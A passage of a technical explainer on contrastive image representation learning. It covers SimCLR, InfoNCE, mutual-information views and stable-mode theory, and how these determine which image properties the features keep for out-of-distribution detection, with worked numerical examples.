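# What contrastive image representations retain beyond class labels, and how this affects out-of-distribution detection

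## What are contrastive image representations, and what is out-of-distribution detection?

Contrastive learning is a method of training a neural network on images without class labels. The network turns each image into a feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training adjusts the network so that two altered copies of the same image get similar vectors and different images get dissimilar ones. These vectors are called contrastive representations. Researchers developed the main forms of the method for images between 2018 and 2021, to learn features from large unlabelled collections and reuse those features for tasks such as classification.

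Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a system was trained on. Inputs like the training data are called in-distribution (ID). A classifier trained to sort images into ten kinds of animal and vehicle has to put a handwritten 7 into one of those ten classes. A detector should flag the 7 before anyone acts on the result.

Contrastive representations matter for out-of-distribution detection because many detectors work on features rather than raw pixels. Contrastive training does not use class labels, so its features may hold non-label information, meaning anything about an image that the class labels in use do not depend on, such as hue, texture or background. The features may also lack information that the classes do depend on.

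### One photograph through training

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a procedure that begins by altering a photograph twice at random. Each alteration, or augmentation, crops the image, resizes the crop to the original dimensions, distorts the colours and may blur the result. From a photograph of a puppy on a lawn, this might produce two views, one of the puppy's head with a greenish tint and one, nearly grey, of its hind legs and a strip of lawn.

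An encoder, in most of the experiments the standard 50-layer network ResNet-50, turns each view into a vector of 2,048 numbers. A much smaller two-layer network, the projection head, then maps that vector to 128 numbers, and the training loss compares only these shorter vectors. After training, users discard the head and keep the encoder.

Chen and colleagues supported this choice with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on frozen features to predict some property. Here the probes predicted the class of photographs in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Probes on the encoder's output were more accurate than probes on the head's output by more than 10 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conjectured that the loss trains the head's output to ignore whatever the augmentations change, which can include an object's colour or orientation,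 while the layer before the head can retain more of this information.

A linear probe finds only what a weighted sum of the features can separate. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), a linear probe on features of speech recordings identified speech sounds with 64.6% accuracy, while a classifier with one hidden layer reached 72.5% on the same features. A poor linear probe result is therefore weak evidence that the features lack a property.

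Finally, SimCLR compares each view with the others in its batch. A batch of N photographs gives 2N views. Each view has one match, the other view of the same photograph, and the remaining 2(N − 1) views are non-matches. At the largest batch size Chen and colleagues tried, 8,192 photographs, each view had 16,382 non-matches. For a view of a puppy, a photograph of another puppy counts as a non-match, just as a photograph of a truck does. This is called instance discrimination, because it in effect treats every image as its own class.

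### The InfoNCE loss

The loss that scores this comparison goes back to van den Oord and colleagues, who named it InfoNCE. For one view it reads

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(s_+/\tau)}{\exp(s_+/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s_k/\tau)}$$

Here $s_+$ is the similarity between the view and its match, $s_1$ to $s_K$ are its similarities to the K non-matches, and $\tau$ is a positive number called the temperature. SimCLR measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two projected vectors, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the true match among the K + 1 candidates. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows as it falls.

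Suppose the puppy's first view has a similarity of 0.8 to its match, 0.3 to the other puppy and −0.1 to the truck. With a temperature of 0.5, the three exponentials are $e^{1.6} = 4.95$, $e^{0.6} = 1.82$ and $e^{-0.2} = 0.82$, which add up to 7.59. The match has a probability of 4.95/7.59, or 0.65, and the loss is −ln 0.65 = 0.43. Equal similarities would have given a loss of ln 3, about 1.10.

Lowering the temperature exaggerates the differences between similarities. At 0.1, the same three numbers give the match a probability of 0.993 and a loss of 0.007. The temperature also sets how strongly the loss pushes away each non-match relative to the others. At 0.5 the loss pushes the other puppy away about 2.2 times as hard as the truck, and at 0.1 about 55 times as hard, so a low temperature concentrates training on the most similar non-matches. Chen and colleagues got the best probe accuracy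 on ImageNet at a middle value, with 64.4% at a temperature of 0.1, against 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1. Probe accuracy was lower at 0.05 than at 0.1 even though the network picked out the true match more often (90.5% against 87.8%), so better matching did not mean better features.

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference of two logarithms, so the loss splits into two terms:

$$\ell = -\frac{s_+}{\tau} + \log\Big(\exp(s_+/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s_k/\tau)\Big)$$

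In the worked case these are −1.60 and 2.03. The first term falls when the two views of the puppy move together, and the second falls when the other puppy and the truck move away. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, named the two effects alignment and uniformity and showed what they become with a very large number of non-matches. As that number, M, grows, the average loss minus log M approaches

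$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\big[\exp(f(x^-)\cdot f(x)/\tau)\big]\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ are the vectors of two views of one image, rescaled to length one, and $x^-$ is a random draw from the data. The first term is at its minimum exactly when both views of every image receive identical vectors. The second is at its minimum when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere of all length-one vectors, provided some encoder can achieve this. On a finite collection no encoder can have both, since perfect alignment leaves a single point for each photograph and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere evenly.

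These two terms give a rough idea of what the features contain. Alignment removes what differs between two views of the same photograph, and uniformity favours information that distinguishes one photograph from another. Neither term uses species labels, and a lawn may be as useful as a puppy for distinguishing photographs.

Mutual information makes the idea more exact. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and is defined as I(a; b) = H(a) − H(a|b), where H(a) is the uncertainty about a and H(a|b) is the uncertainty that remains once b is known. If a has two equally likely values and b determines which one it takes, I(a; b) is one bit, and if a and b are independent, it is zero. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) matches the two terms of this formula to the two terms of the loss. The spreading term stands in for H(a),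 the uncertainty about a view's features, and alignment lowers H(a|b), the uncertainty that remains once the features of the other view are known.

Van den Oord and colleagues proved that the mutual information between the matched items is at least the logarithm of the number of candidates minus the average InfoNCE loss. If 0.43 were the average loss over a whole collection with three candidates each time, the bound would be 1.10 − 0.43 = 0.67, or about one bit in base-2 logarithms. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) show that the loss does not measure mutual information, although many researchers have treated it as if it did. The estimate can never exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, and it is too low even when the true value is within that limit. When the true value is 2 bits, the InfoNCE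 estimate is at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 bits with 64. Ryu and colleagues also built a corrected loss that estimates mutual information much more accurately, but it did not improve the features on later tasks. Even an accurate estimate would not identify which properties the information is about, because one bit about the lawn counts as much as one bit about the dog.

### Relatives of SimCLR

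*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced Momentum Contrast, or MoCo, which uses the same matching task but takes its non-matches from a queue of feature vectors from recent batches. The number of non-matches therefore doesn't depend on how many images fit into memory at once. Vectors in the queue become outdated as the encoder changes, so MoCo computes them with a second encoder that changes slowly. At each step, the second encoder's weights become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the main encoder's. SimCLR uses large batches instead of a queue and a second encoder.

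Ordinary classifier training uses labels from the start. The network outputs one score per class, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. The formula has the same form as InfoNCE, with a fixed list of classes in place of the candidate images. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method between SimCLR and classifier training. It keeps SimCLR's views, encoder and projection head, but counts all images of the same class as matches and averages the loss over them. This loss therefore pulls the second puppy closer, whereas SimCLR pushes it away.

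Some methods compare views without explicit non-matches. They risk collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same vector and all views therefore agree perfectly. InfoNCE avoids collapse by pushing non-matches apart. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) uses a loss with three parts. One pulls the two views together, another penalises any feature whose spread across the batch drops below a set value, and the third pushes the correlations between features towards zero. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) gets a similar effect from a single table of correlations between the features of the first views and those of the second. Its loss pushes each feature's correlation with its counterpart towards 1 and all the others towards 0. DINO belongs to a family of methods in which a student network learns to predict the output of a teacher network, whose weights are a running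 average of the student's. Bardes and colleagues remarked in 2021 that nobody clearly understood why networks of this family avoid collapse.

These methods do at least as well as SimCLR on the linear probe. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Bardes and colleagues report 69.3% for SimCLR and 73.2% for both VICReg and Barlow Twins, compared with 76.5% for a network trained with labels. These figures measure accuracy only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so two encoders with equal scores may still differ a great deal in what information they retain about colour or background.

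### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An OOD detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score should be higher for more unusual inputs, for example the distance between an image's features and those of the training images. The detector flags inputs that score above the threshold and accepts the rest. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more ordinary ones.

Researchers mostly compare detectors using two metrics. Suppose a detector gives five ID images scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and five OOD images scores of 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

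AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random ID input. The five OOD and five ID images here form 25 pairs. The OOD image with score 4 scores higher than three ID images, the one with score 6 scores higher than four, and the other three each score higher than all five. That makes 22 correct pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 0.88. Perfect separation gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. Many papers multiply AUROC by 100, so this result would appear as 88.

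FPR95 (false positive rate, with ID inputs as the "positives") instead fixes the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts. A lower FPR95 is better. With five ID images, accepting four would give only 80%, so the detector has to accept all five, which requires a threshold of 7. It then also accepts the OOD images with scores 4 and 6, which are two of the five, so the FPR95 is 40%.

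FPR95 depends heavily on the few most unusual ID images. If the images with scores 6 and 7 swapped places, AUROC would rise only from 0.88 to 0.92, while FPR95 would fall from 40% to 20%. The two metrics can also rank detectors differently. In *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. With the same scoring formula, MoCo features had a better AUROC than features from cross-entropy training (0.908 against 0.891) but a worse FPR95 (40.8% against 28.3%). Any claim that one kind of feature detects better than another should therefore include the metric it is based on.

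It should also name the OOD data, which matter at least as much. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?*, distinguish three levels of difficulty:

| Type | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Far OOD | Both the classes and the style of image | Training on MNIST (handwritten digits), testing on CIFAR-10 |
| Near OOD | The classes, in a similar style | Training on CIFAR-10, testing on CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs, 100 other classes) |
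| Adjacent OOD | Classes held out of the same dataset | Training on some of the seven expressions in a set of face photographs, testing on the others |

Adjacent OOD is a more recent test, in which Yang and colleagues hold out a random quarter of the classes and repeat the test with different splits. In the face photographs, the same person may be smiling in the training data and frowning in the test data, so the two images are almost the same except for the expression, which determines the class.

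The boundary between near and far out-of-distribution data is partly a convention. Keshtmand and colleagues based theirs on how readily an ensemble of three classifiers mistook out-of-distribution images for a training class, and they chose the cut-off by hand. By that measure, CIFAR-100 is near for a network trained on CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 falls on both sides of the cut-off for a network trained on CIFAR-100.

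*OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for comparing detectors, reports the criticism that early tests often used easy OOD sets, on which a detector could do well by picking up superficial differences between two datasets. Testing MNIST against CIFAR-10 is open to this objection. The MNIST digits are grey and most of the CIFAR-10 photographs are in colour, so a single feature measuring colour saturation would separate them almost perfectly. The same feature would be of little use for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and no use for telling a frown from a smile.

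Two images with the same feature vector get the same score, whatever formula turns features into a score. Yang and colleagues put this in terms of mutual information. If the features have no mutual information with whether an input is ID or OOD, no detector built on them can reduce the uncertainty about which it is. Detection therefore depends on which differences between images contrastive training keeps in the features, and on whether those differences set unfamiliar inputs apart.

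## Which information does the contrastive objective keep, and which does it discard?

Alignment and uniformity favour features that agree between the two views of a photograph and differ between photographs. One view of the puppy is greenish and the other nearly grey, so a feature that recorded the tint would raise the loss. Fur texture mostly survives cropping and recolouring, and it distinguishes the puppy from the truck. The augmentations, which people choose before training, therefore largely determine what the features retain.

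This rule is only approximate because most augmentations alter a property in some views but not others, and a network may keep information that the training objective does not reward.

### Sufficient and minimal representations

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, put the rule in terms of mutual information. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be two views of a photograph, and let $z$ be the features of the first view. The features are sufficient if

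$$I(z; v_2) = I(v_1; v_2)$$

which means that encoding loses none of the information that the first view carries about the second. Among all sufficient features, the minimal ones have the smallest $I(z; v_1)$, so they hold as little as possible about their own view. A minimal sufficient representation keeps what the two views share and nothing else.

Suppose photographs differ only in shape and hue, each with two equally likely values, and the augmentation keeps the shape but gives each view a new random hue. Two views of the same photograph then share one bit of information, the shape.

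| What the features of the first view hold | $I(z; v_2)$ | $I(z; v_1)$ | Sufficient | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes | Yes |
| Shape and hue | 1 bit | 2 bits | Yes | No |
| Hue | 0 bits | 1 bit | No | No |

Contrastive training aims to raise the mutual information between the features of the two views, which can never exceed $I(v_1; v_2)$. A perfectly trained network would reach this limit, and its features would be sufficient. They need not be minimal. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) uses the chain rule of information theory to split what the features hold into a predictive part and a superfluous part:

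$$I(v_1; z) = \underbrace{I(v_2; z)}_{\text{predictive}} + \underbrace{I(v_1; z \mid v_2)}_{\text{superfluous}}$$

Maximizing the predictive part does not limit the superfluous part. In the table, "shape" and "shape and hue" both reach the predictive maximum of one bit.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, argue that contrastive features are nevertheless approximately minimal, because the only training signal for one view is the other view. This is plausible for the vectors that the loss compares. If those vectors encoded a random hue, matching views would be less similar and the loss would be higher. The claim is less plausible for the encoder's output, one step earlier, because the encoder can keep the hue without raising the loss if the projection head then removes it.

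Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, built a theory around this gap, in line with the earlier conjecture of Chen and colleagues about why the layer before the head works better. Write $z$ for the encoder's features, $h$ for the head's output, $R$ for the training target (which views match) and $y$ for a class label that the network never sees. Ouyang and colleagues proved that

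$$I(z; y) \ge I(z; R) + I(R; y) - I(z; h)$$

Because the last term has a minus sign, the guarantee for the encoder improves when the head passes on less of what the encoder holds, as long as the encoder still has what the matching task needs. Ouyang and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with heads of different depths and widths, and found that their estimate of this bound correlated strongly with accuracy on the class labels. Mutual information is hard to compute precisely, so they used a stand-in for it, and the experiment supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

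The encoder's features can therefore hold more information than the loss requires. The theory does not determine how much more, so this has to be measured on trained encoders.

### Good views for one task and for unknown tasks

If features were exactly minimal, the choice of views would settle what they contain. Tian and colleagues started from this assumption to work out the best views for a task with a known label $y$. The best views share as little information as possible, while each of them still holds everything that the photograph $x$ reveals about the label:

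$$\min I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

Tian and colleagues' InfoMin principle holds that two views of an image should share only the information needed to predict the label. Sharing less loses some of that information, while sharing more leaves irrelevant information in the features, which can make a later classifier generalise worse. Accuracy should therefore first rise and then fall as the views share less.

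They tested this by cutting two 64 × 64 pixel patches from one high-resolution image and moving them apart. As the offset grew from 64 to 384 pixels, the estimated shared information fell, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to a peak at 128 pixels and then fell. Varying the strength of cropping or colour distortion on ImageNet produced the same rise and fall in accuracy. A stronger set of augmentations based on the principle raised probe accuracy on ImageNet to 73.0%, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR.

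In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues directly controlled what the views shared. They made videos of a handwritten digit moving across a background photograph. One view was a run of frames, and the other was a single image that shared only the digit, only the background or only the digit's position with a later frame. They then trained linear probes to predict each of the three properties.

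| Shared by the two views | Digit error | Background error | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 pixels |

With ten digits and ten kinds of background, guessing gives an error of about 90%. Probes could recover almost no information about a class that the views did not share, except for some about the digit when the views shared its position. However, the network did not always learn the properties that the views did share, because learning one could keep it from learning another.

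The InfoMin principle is of limited help for out-of-distribution detection, because it requires a known task. Wang and colleagues calculated what minimal features lose on any other task $T$:

$$I(z_{\min}; T) = I(v_1; T) - I(v_1; T \mid v_2)$$

The last term is the information about the task that is in one view but not the other. In the example with shape and hue, if the task is to predict the input's hue, the entire bit is lost. Someone building a detector cannot list in advance all the ways future inputs may be unusual, so they cannot choose views that share exactly the right information. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a term to the loss that encourages features to retain information about their own view, for example by reconstructing the view from them. This improved SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the student-teacher method BYOL on later tasks. However, the extra loss term encourages features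 to retain information of every kind, not specifically what a particular detector will need.

### Separating content from style

In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem about which properties the features keep. They assume that a function $f$ generates each image $x$ from hidden variables, which are divided into content $c$ and style $s$. They also assume that an augmentation never changes the content and changes a random subset of the style variables each time.

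"Content" is a technical term here for whatever the augmentations leave unchanged. For example, the direction a dog faces is style if the augmentations include mirror images, but may be content if they do not.

The theorem rests on four conditions:

- The function $f$ is smooth and invertible with a smooth inverse, so the image determines the hidden variables.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and their probability density is positive almost everywhere.
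- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and when it changes it can take any value close to its old one.
- The features have exactly as many dimensions as the content, and the encoder $g$ is a smooth function that minimises the loss below over the whole data distribution.

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2\big] - H(g(x))$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the augmented image and $H$ is the entropy of the features, which measures how widely they spread. The two terms correspond to alignment and uniformity, and InfoNCE approaches a loss of this kind as the number of non-matches grows. Under these conditions, the features are an invertible function of the content, so they retain all of it and no information about style beyond what can be inferred from the content.

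The proof begins with an encoder that uses only the content and spreads it evenly over the feature space. This encoder has both perfect alignment and the largest possible entropy, so every other minimiser must have both too. A minimiser's features must depend only on the content, because if they depended on style anywhere, some augmentation would change them and alignment would no longer be perfect. The features also keep all of the content, because a smooth function that spreads the content evenly over a space of the same dimension cannot give two different contents the same features.

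Von Kügelgen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with five content and five style variables. They used regression to predict each group from the features and measured $R^2$, the share of the variance explained. When content and style were independent and every style variable changed, $R^2$ was 1.00 for content and 0.07 for style. When style depended on content, $R^2$ for style rose to 0.80, because content predicted much of the style. So even if a regression can predict a property from trained features, training may not have preserved the property itself, only something correlated with it.

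They also rendered images of seven kinds of object with known positions, rotations and hues, and trained an encoder with InfoNCE under different augmentations. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier for class, where guessing gives about 0.14, and $R^2$ for the other properties.

| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
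| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Colour distortion removed nearly all the information about hue, and cropping removed nearly all the information about position, as the theory predicts. With both augmentations together, position became readable again, possibly because an object's properties depend on one another in this dataset.

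The results for object class fit the theorem less well. Neither augmentation changes an object's class, so class should count as content in every row, but it was readable with high accuracy only in the last. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that the theorem's conditions may fail in practice because class is not a continuous variable, and because real augmentations change several variables together and produce images that no setting of the hidden variables could have generated. They add that training uses finite data and may not find the best solution. With crops alone, hue helped to match the views, and the network learned the background and object hues well but little about the object's class.

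### How stable is each property across views?

The theorem separates properties that augmentations never change from properties that they sometimes change. Most real properties survive some augmentations but not others. A crop may preserve a dog's outline nine times out of ten, but the theorem still treats the outline as style. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) replaces this division with a number for each property.

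Let $f$ be any function that assigns a number to a view, for example +1 for a red object and −1 for a blue one. Luthra and colleagues define the two-view operator $T$ by

$$(Tf)(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X^{(2)}) \mid X^{(1)} = x\big]$$

$Tf(x)$ is the average of $f$ over all the second views that could be paired with the view $x$. If $f$ measures hue and recolouring is completely random, $Tf(x)$ is zero for every $x$. If $f$ measures shape and the augmentations never change shape, $Tf(x) = f(x)$.

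For certain functions, the operator does nothing except multiply by a constant:

$$T\psi = \lambda\psi$$

These functions are the eigenfunctions of the operator, here called modes, and the constant $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. It lies between 0 and 1. For a mode with mean zero and variance one, it equals the correlation between the mode's values on two views of the same photograph. Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, express the same fact as an average squared difference:

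$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\psi(X^{(1)}) - \psi(X^{(2)}))^2\big] = 2 - 2\lambda$$

A mode with eigenvalue 1 never changes between views, while for a mode with eigenvalue 0, the value in one view doesn't help predict the average value in the other.

Luthra and colleagues study an idealised training objective, in which a network with $r$ features maximises the average inner product between the feature vectors of two views. The features must have mean zero and variance one and be uncorrelated with each other, a condition called whitening. Without it, the network could collapse or repeat its best feature $r$ times. They prove that the best features span the $r$ modes with the largest eigenvalues, meaning that each mode is a weighted sum of the features and vice versa, provided that the last eigenvalue included is strictly larger than the first one left out. *Contextures* (2025) contains a closely related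 and more general result for any two paired variables, such as two views of a photograph.

### An example with three factors

Suppose images have three independent factors (shape, texture and hue), each equally likely to be +1 or −1. To make a view, the augmentation resamples shape with probability 0.1, texture with probability 0.3 and hue with probability 0.8. A resampled factor keeps its old value half the time.

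Both views keep the original shape with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Otherwise, at least one view has a new random shape, so the two shapes are unrelated. The correlation between the views' shapes, and therefore the eigenvalue for shape, is 0.81. Similarly, the eigenvalue is 0.7² = 0.49 for texture and 0.2² = 0.04 for hue.

Products of factors are also modes. For example, shape times texture is +1 when the two factors have the same sign and −1 otherwise. Because the factors are independent, its eigenvalue is the product 0.81 × 0.49, or about 0.40. The last column of the table shows the eigenvalues when the augmentation no longer changes hue.

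| Mode | Eigenvalue with recolouring | Eigenvalue without recolouring |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Texture | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Shape × texture | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Hue | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Hue × shape | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Hue × texture | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Hue × shape × texture | 0.02 | 0.40 |

When the augmentation is recolouring and the network has three features, it keeps shape, texture and shape × texture, and loses hue. Two images that differ only in hue then have the same feature vector. If a detector built on these features were given only red objects as in-distribution data, it could not flag an object for being blue.

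Without recolouring, hue is the most stable mode. The three features now hold hue, shape and hue × shape, and the network loses texture. The augmentation treats texture as before, so its eigenvalue is still 0.49, but two other modes now rank above it. Changing how the augmentations treat colour can therefore remove information about other attributes, such as texture.

The number of features also affects what the representation keeps. With recolouring, a fourth feature would hold hue, despite its eigenvalue of only 0.04, because no more stable mode remains. Similarly, in simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, features with more dimensions than the content used the extra dimensions for style. Real encoders have hundreds or thousands of features, but natural images also have far more than seven modes. Many of those modes are products like shape × texture, which take up a dimension but contain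 no information beyond the factors themselves. They do help a linear probe, which could not tell whether shape and texture have the same sign if those were its only features.

### Captured posterior energy

The modes do not depend on labels. To find out whether the network keeps the information needed for a task, Luthra and colleagues compare the task with the modes that the network keeps. They consider a label $Y$ that is +1 for half of the images and −1 for the other half. The posterior score $\eta(x)$ is the average value of $Y$ given a view $x$. It is +1 or −1 when the view determines the label, and 0 when both labels are equally likely.

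The score is a weighted sum of modes, with weights $\beta_1, \beta_2$ and so on. The captured posterior energy $B$ adds up the squares of the weights on the modes that the network keeps:

$$B = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \beta_j^2$$

$B$ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the score a weighted sum of the features can reproduce, however the network was trained. If a single view leaves some doubt about the label, $B$ cannot reach 1 even with perfect features. In that case, Luthra and colleagues suggest dividing $B$ by the total energy of the score.

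In the example with recolouring and three features, a label that depends only on the shape in the view has $B = 1$, and one that depends only on its hue has $B = 0$. A label can also be partly retained. For example, the majority sign of the three factors equals half of (shape + texture + hue − shape × texture × hue), so each of the four modes has a squared weight of 0.25. The network keeps two of these modes, shape and texture, so $B = 0.5$.

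For whitened features, $B$ also determines how far apart the two classes lie relative to their spread. The class averages lie at a distance of $\sqrt{B}$ on opposite sides of the origin, so the squared distance between them is $4B$. Along the line through both averages, as in every direction, the total variance is 1. The difference between the classes accounts for $B$ of it, which leaves an average variance of $1 - B$ within each class. Luthra and colleagues define the directional spread as the sum of the two within-class variances along this line, divided by the squared distance:

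$$\frac{2(1-B)}{4B} = \frac{1-B}{2B}$$

The total within-class spread counts the variance in all $r$ directions and comes to $(r - B)/(2B)$. With 64 features, the two measures behave very differently:

| $B$ | Directional spread | Total spread at $r = 64$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.056 | 35.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 319.5 |

At $B = 0.9$, the classes are well separated along one line, yet the total spread is about 630 times the directional spread. Even at $B = 1$, the total would be 31.5. A linear probe can therefore be very accurate even though images of the same class are scattered widely through the feature space, with nearly all of that scatter unrelated to the label. A detector's performance depends heavily on whether its score uses the one direction or all 64.

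Luthra and colleagues also derive a limit on the error of a simple classifier that assigns each image to the nearer class average, using $m$ labelled examples per class to estimate the averages. The error is at most

$$1 - B + \frac{r-B}{m} + \frac{1-B}{1-B+2mB}$$

For $B = 0.9$, 64 features and 500 examples per class, this gives 0.23. Of this, 0.10 comes from the lost part of the task, and almost all the rest comes from estimating the averages in 64 dimensions.

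### Tests on 40 facial attributes

The main experiments used CelebA, a set of 202,599 face photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Luthra and colleagues trained two encoders on these photographs, one with VICReg and one with W-MSE, which pulls matching views together and whitens the features exactly. They also tested three public encoders trained on ImageNet, one each with VICReg, Barlow Twins and I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. For each encoder, they kept the $r$ directions in feature space that were most stable between augmented views and measured $B$ for every attribute.

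The 40 attributes differed widely in how well they could be recovered. For the most recoverable ones, $B$ came close to 1 at moderate $r$, while the average over all 40 stayed lower. Trained encoders captured more than untrained ones over a broad range of $r$. The male/female attribute was among those preserved well. For the W-MSE encoder, the limit on its classification error was 0.490 with one example per class and 0.161 with 500. By the formula above, only a single feature can give a limit as low as 0.490 from one example per class, and that feature must have a $B$ of about 0.81. The encoder's most stable direction thus carried most of the information about this attribute, although it was found without labels.

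Luthra and colleagues next used $B$ from one half of the images to predict the directional spread in the other half. The predictions agreed closely with the measurements over more than two orders of magnitude. This is weaker support for the theory than it may appear, because the formula $(1 - B)/(2B)$ holds for any whitened features, including those of an untrained network. The agreement mainly shows that the estimates carry over to new images.

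Luthra and colleagues also tested the main claim more directly by comparing $B$ for all of an encoder's features with $B$ for its stable directions alone. For the encoders trained on ImageNet, the median difference was below 0.05, even though there were far fewer stable directions than features. For the two encoders trained on CelebA, the stable directions covered nearly the whole space, so close agreement would be expected. For all five encoders, though, the directions came from the encoder's own features, so the comparison would miss any property that is stable across views but that the encoder never learned.

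None of the five encoders uses explicit non-matches. The proof also concerns the idealised objective with whitening, and not InfoNCE. Two earlier papers make the connection to losses that do push non-matches apart. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, treat every possible view as a point in a network of links, with a link between two views if one photograph could produce both. They propose the loss

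$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big]$$

where $x^+$ is a match for $x$ and $x^-$ is an independent random view. HaoChen and colleagues proved that the features with the lowest loss recover the leading eigenvectors of this network of links, up to a rescaling of each view's vector and a linear transformation. These eigenvectors correspond to the most stable modes of the two-view operator.

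Johnson and colleagues covered InfoNCE itself. At the minimum of the loss, the exponential $\exp(s/\tau)$ of the similarity between two views is proportional to

$$\frac{p(v_1, v_2)}{p(v_1)\,p(v_2)}$$

which measures how much more often the two views occur together as a match than they would by chance. The principal components of this ratio are again the modes, in order of their eigenvalues. With InfoNCE, though, the modes belong to the exponentiated similarity and not directly to the feature vectors. Johnson and colleagues needed an additional calculation, kernel principal component analysis, to extract them. On two synthetic tasks with known modes, they recovered the modes approximately, and the accuracy depended on the strength of the augmentations and on the form of the similarity function.

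For SimCLR and MoCo, the order of the eigenvalues therefore describes what a network would learn if it reached the minimum of the loss. An actual network may match most views correctly using a few stable properties, and may then not learn other properties, even if they are just as stable.

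## When several features survive the augmentations, which does the network learn?

Feature suppression occurs when a network fails to learn a usable feature because another, easier one already solves the training task. A suppressed feature is still present in both views, unlike information that the augmentations destroy. Eigenvalues alone do not predict suppression, because they cannot rank properties that never change between views.

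### Colour as a shortcut

The best-known example is colour, which survives random cropping. When Chen and colleagues developed SimCLR, they compared histograms of pixel intensity for several crops of two photographs. The histograms were similar for crops of the same photograph but clearly different between the two photographs. A network could therefore match crops by their colours and learn nothing about objects. Chen and colleagues conjectured that this is a serious problem when random cropping is the only augmentation, so they combined it with random colour distortion.

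Two of their results fit the conjecture. With a single type of augmentation, networks identified the matching views almost perfectly, but linear probes on their features did poorly. When colour distortion increased from an eighth of the standard strength to full strength, probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of networks trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%, presumably because a network trained to predict the class is less prone to rely on the shortcut.

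Recolouring works here because people knew about the shortcut and had an augmentation that removes it without hiding the object. There may be no such augmentation for other easy features.

### Three datasets with competing features

To study suppression, Chen, Luo and Li built three datasets in which two features compete and the experimenter sets the strength of one.

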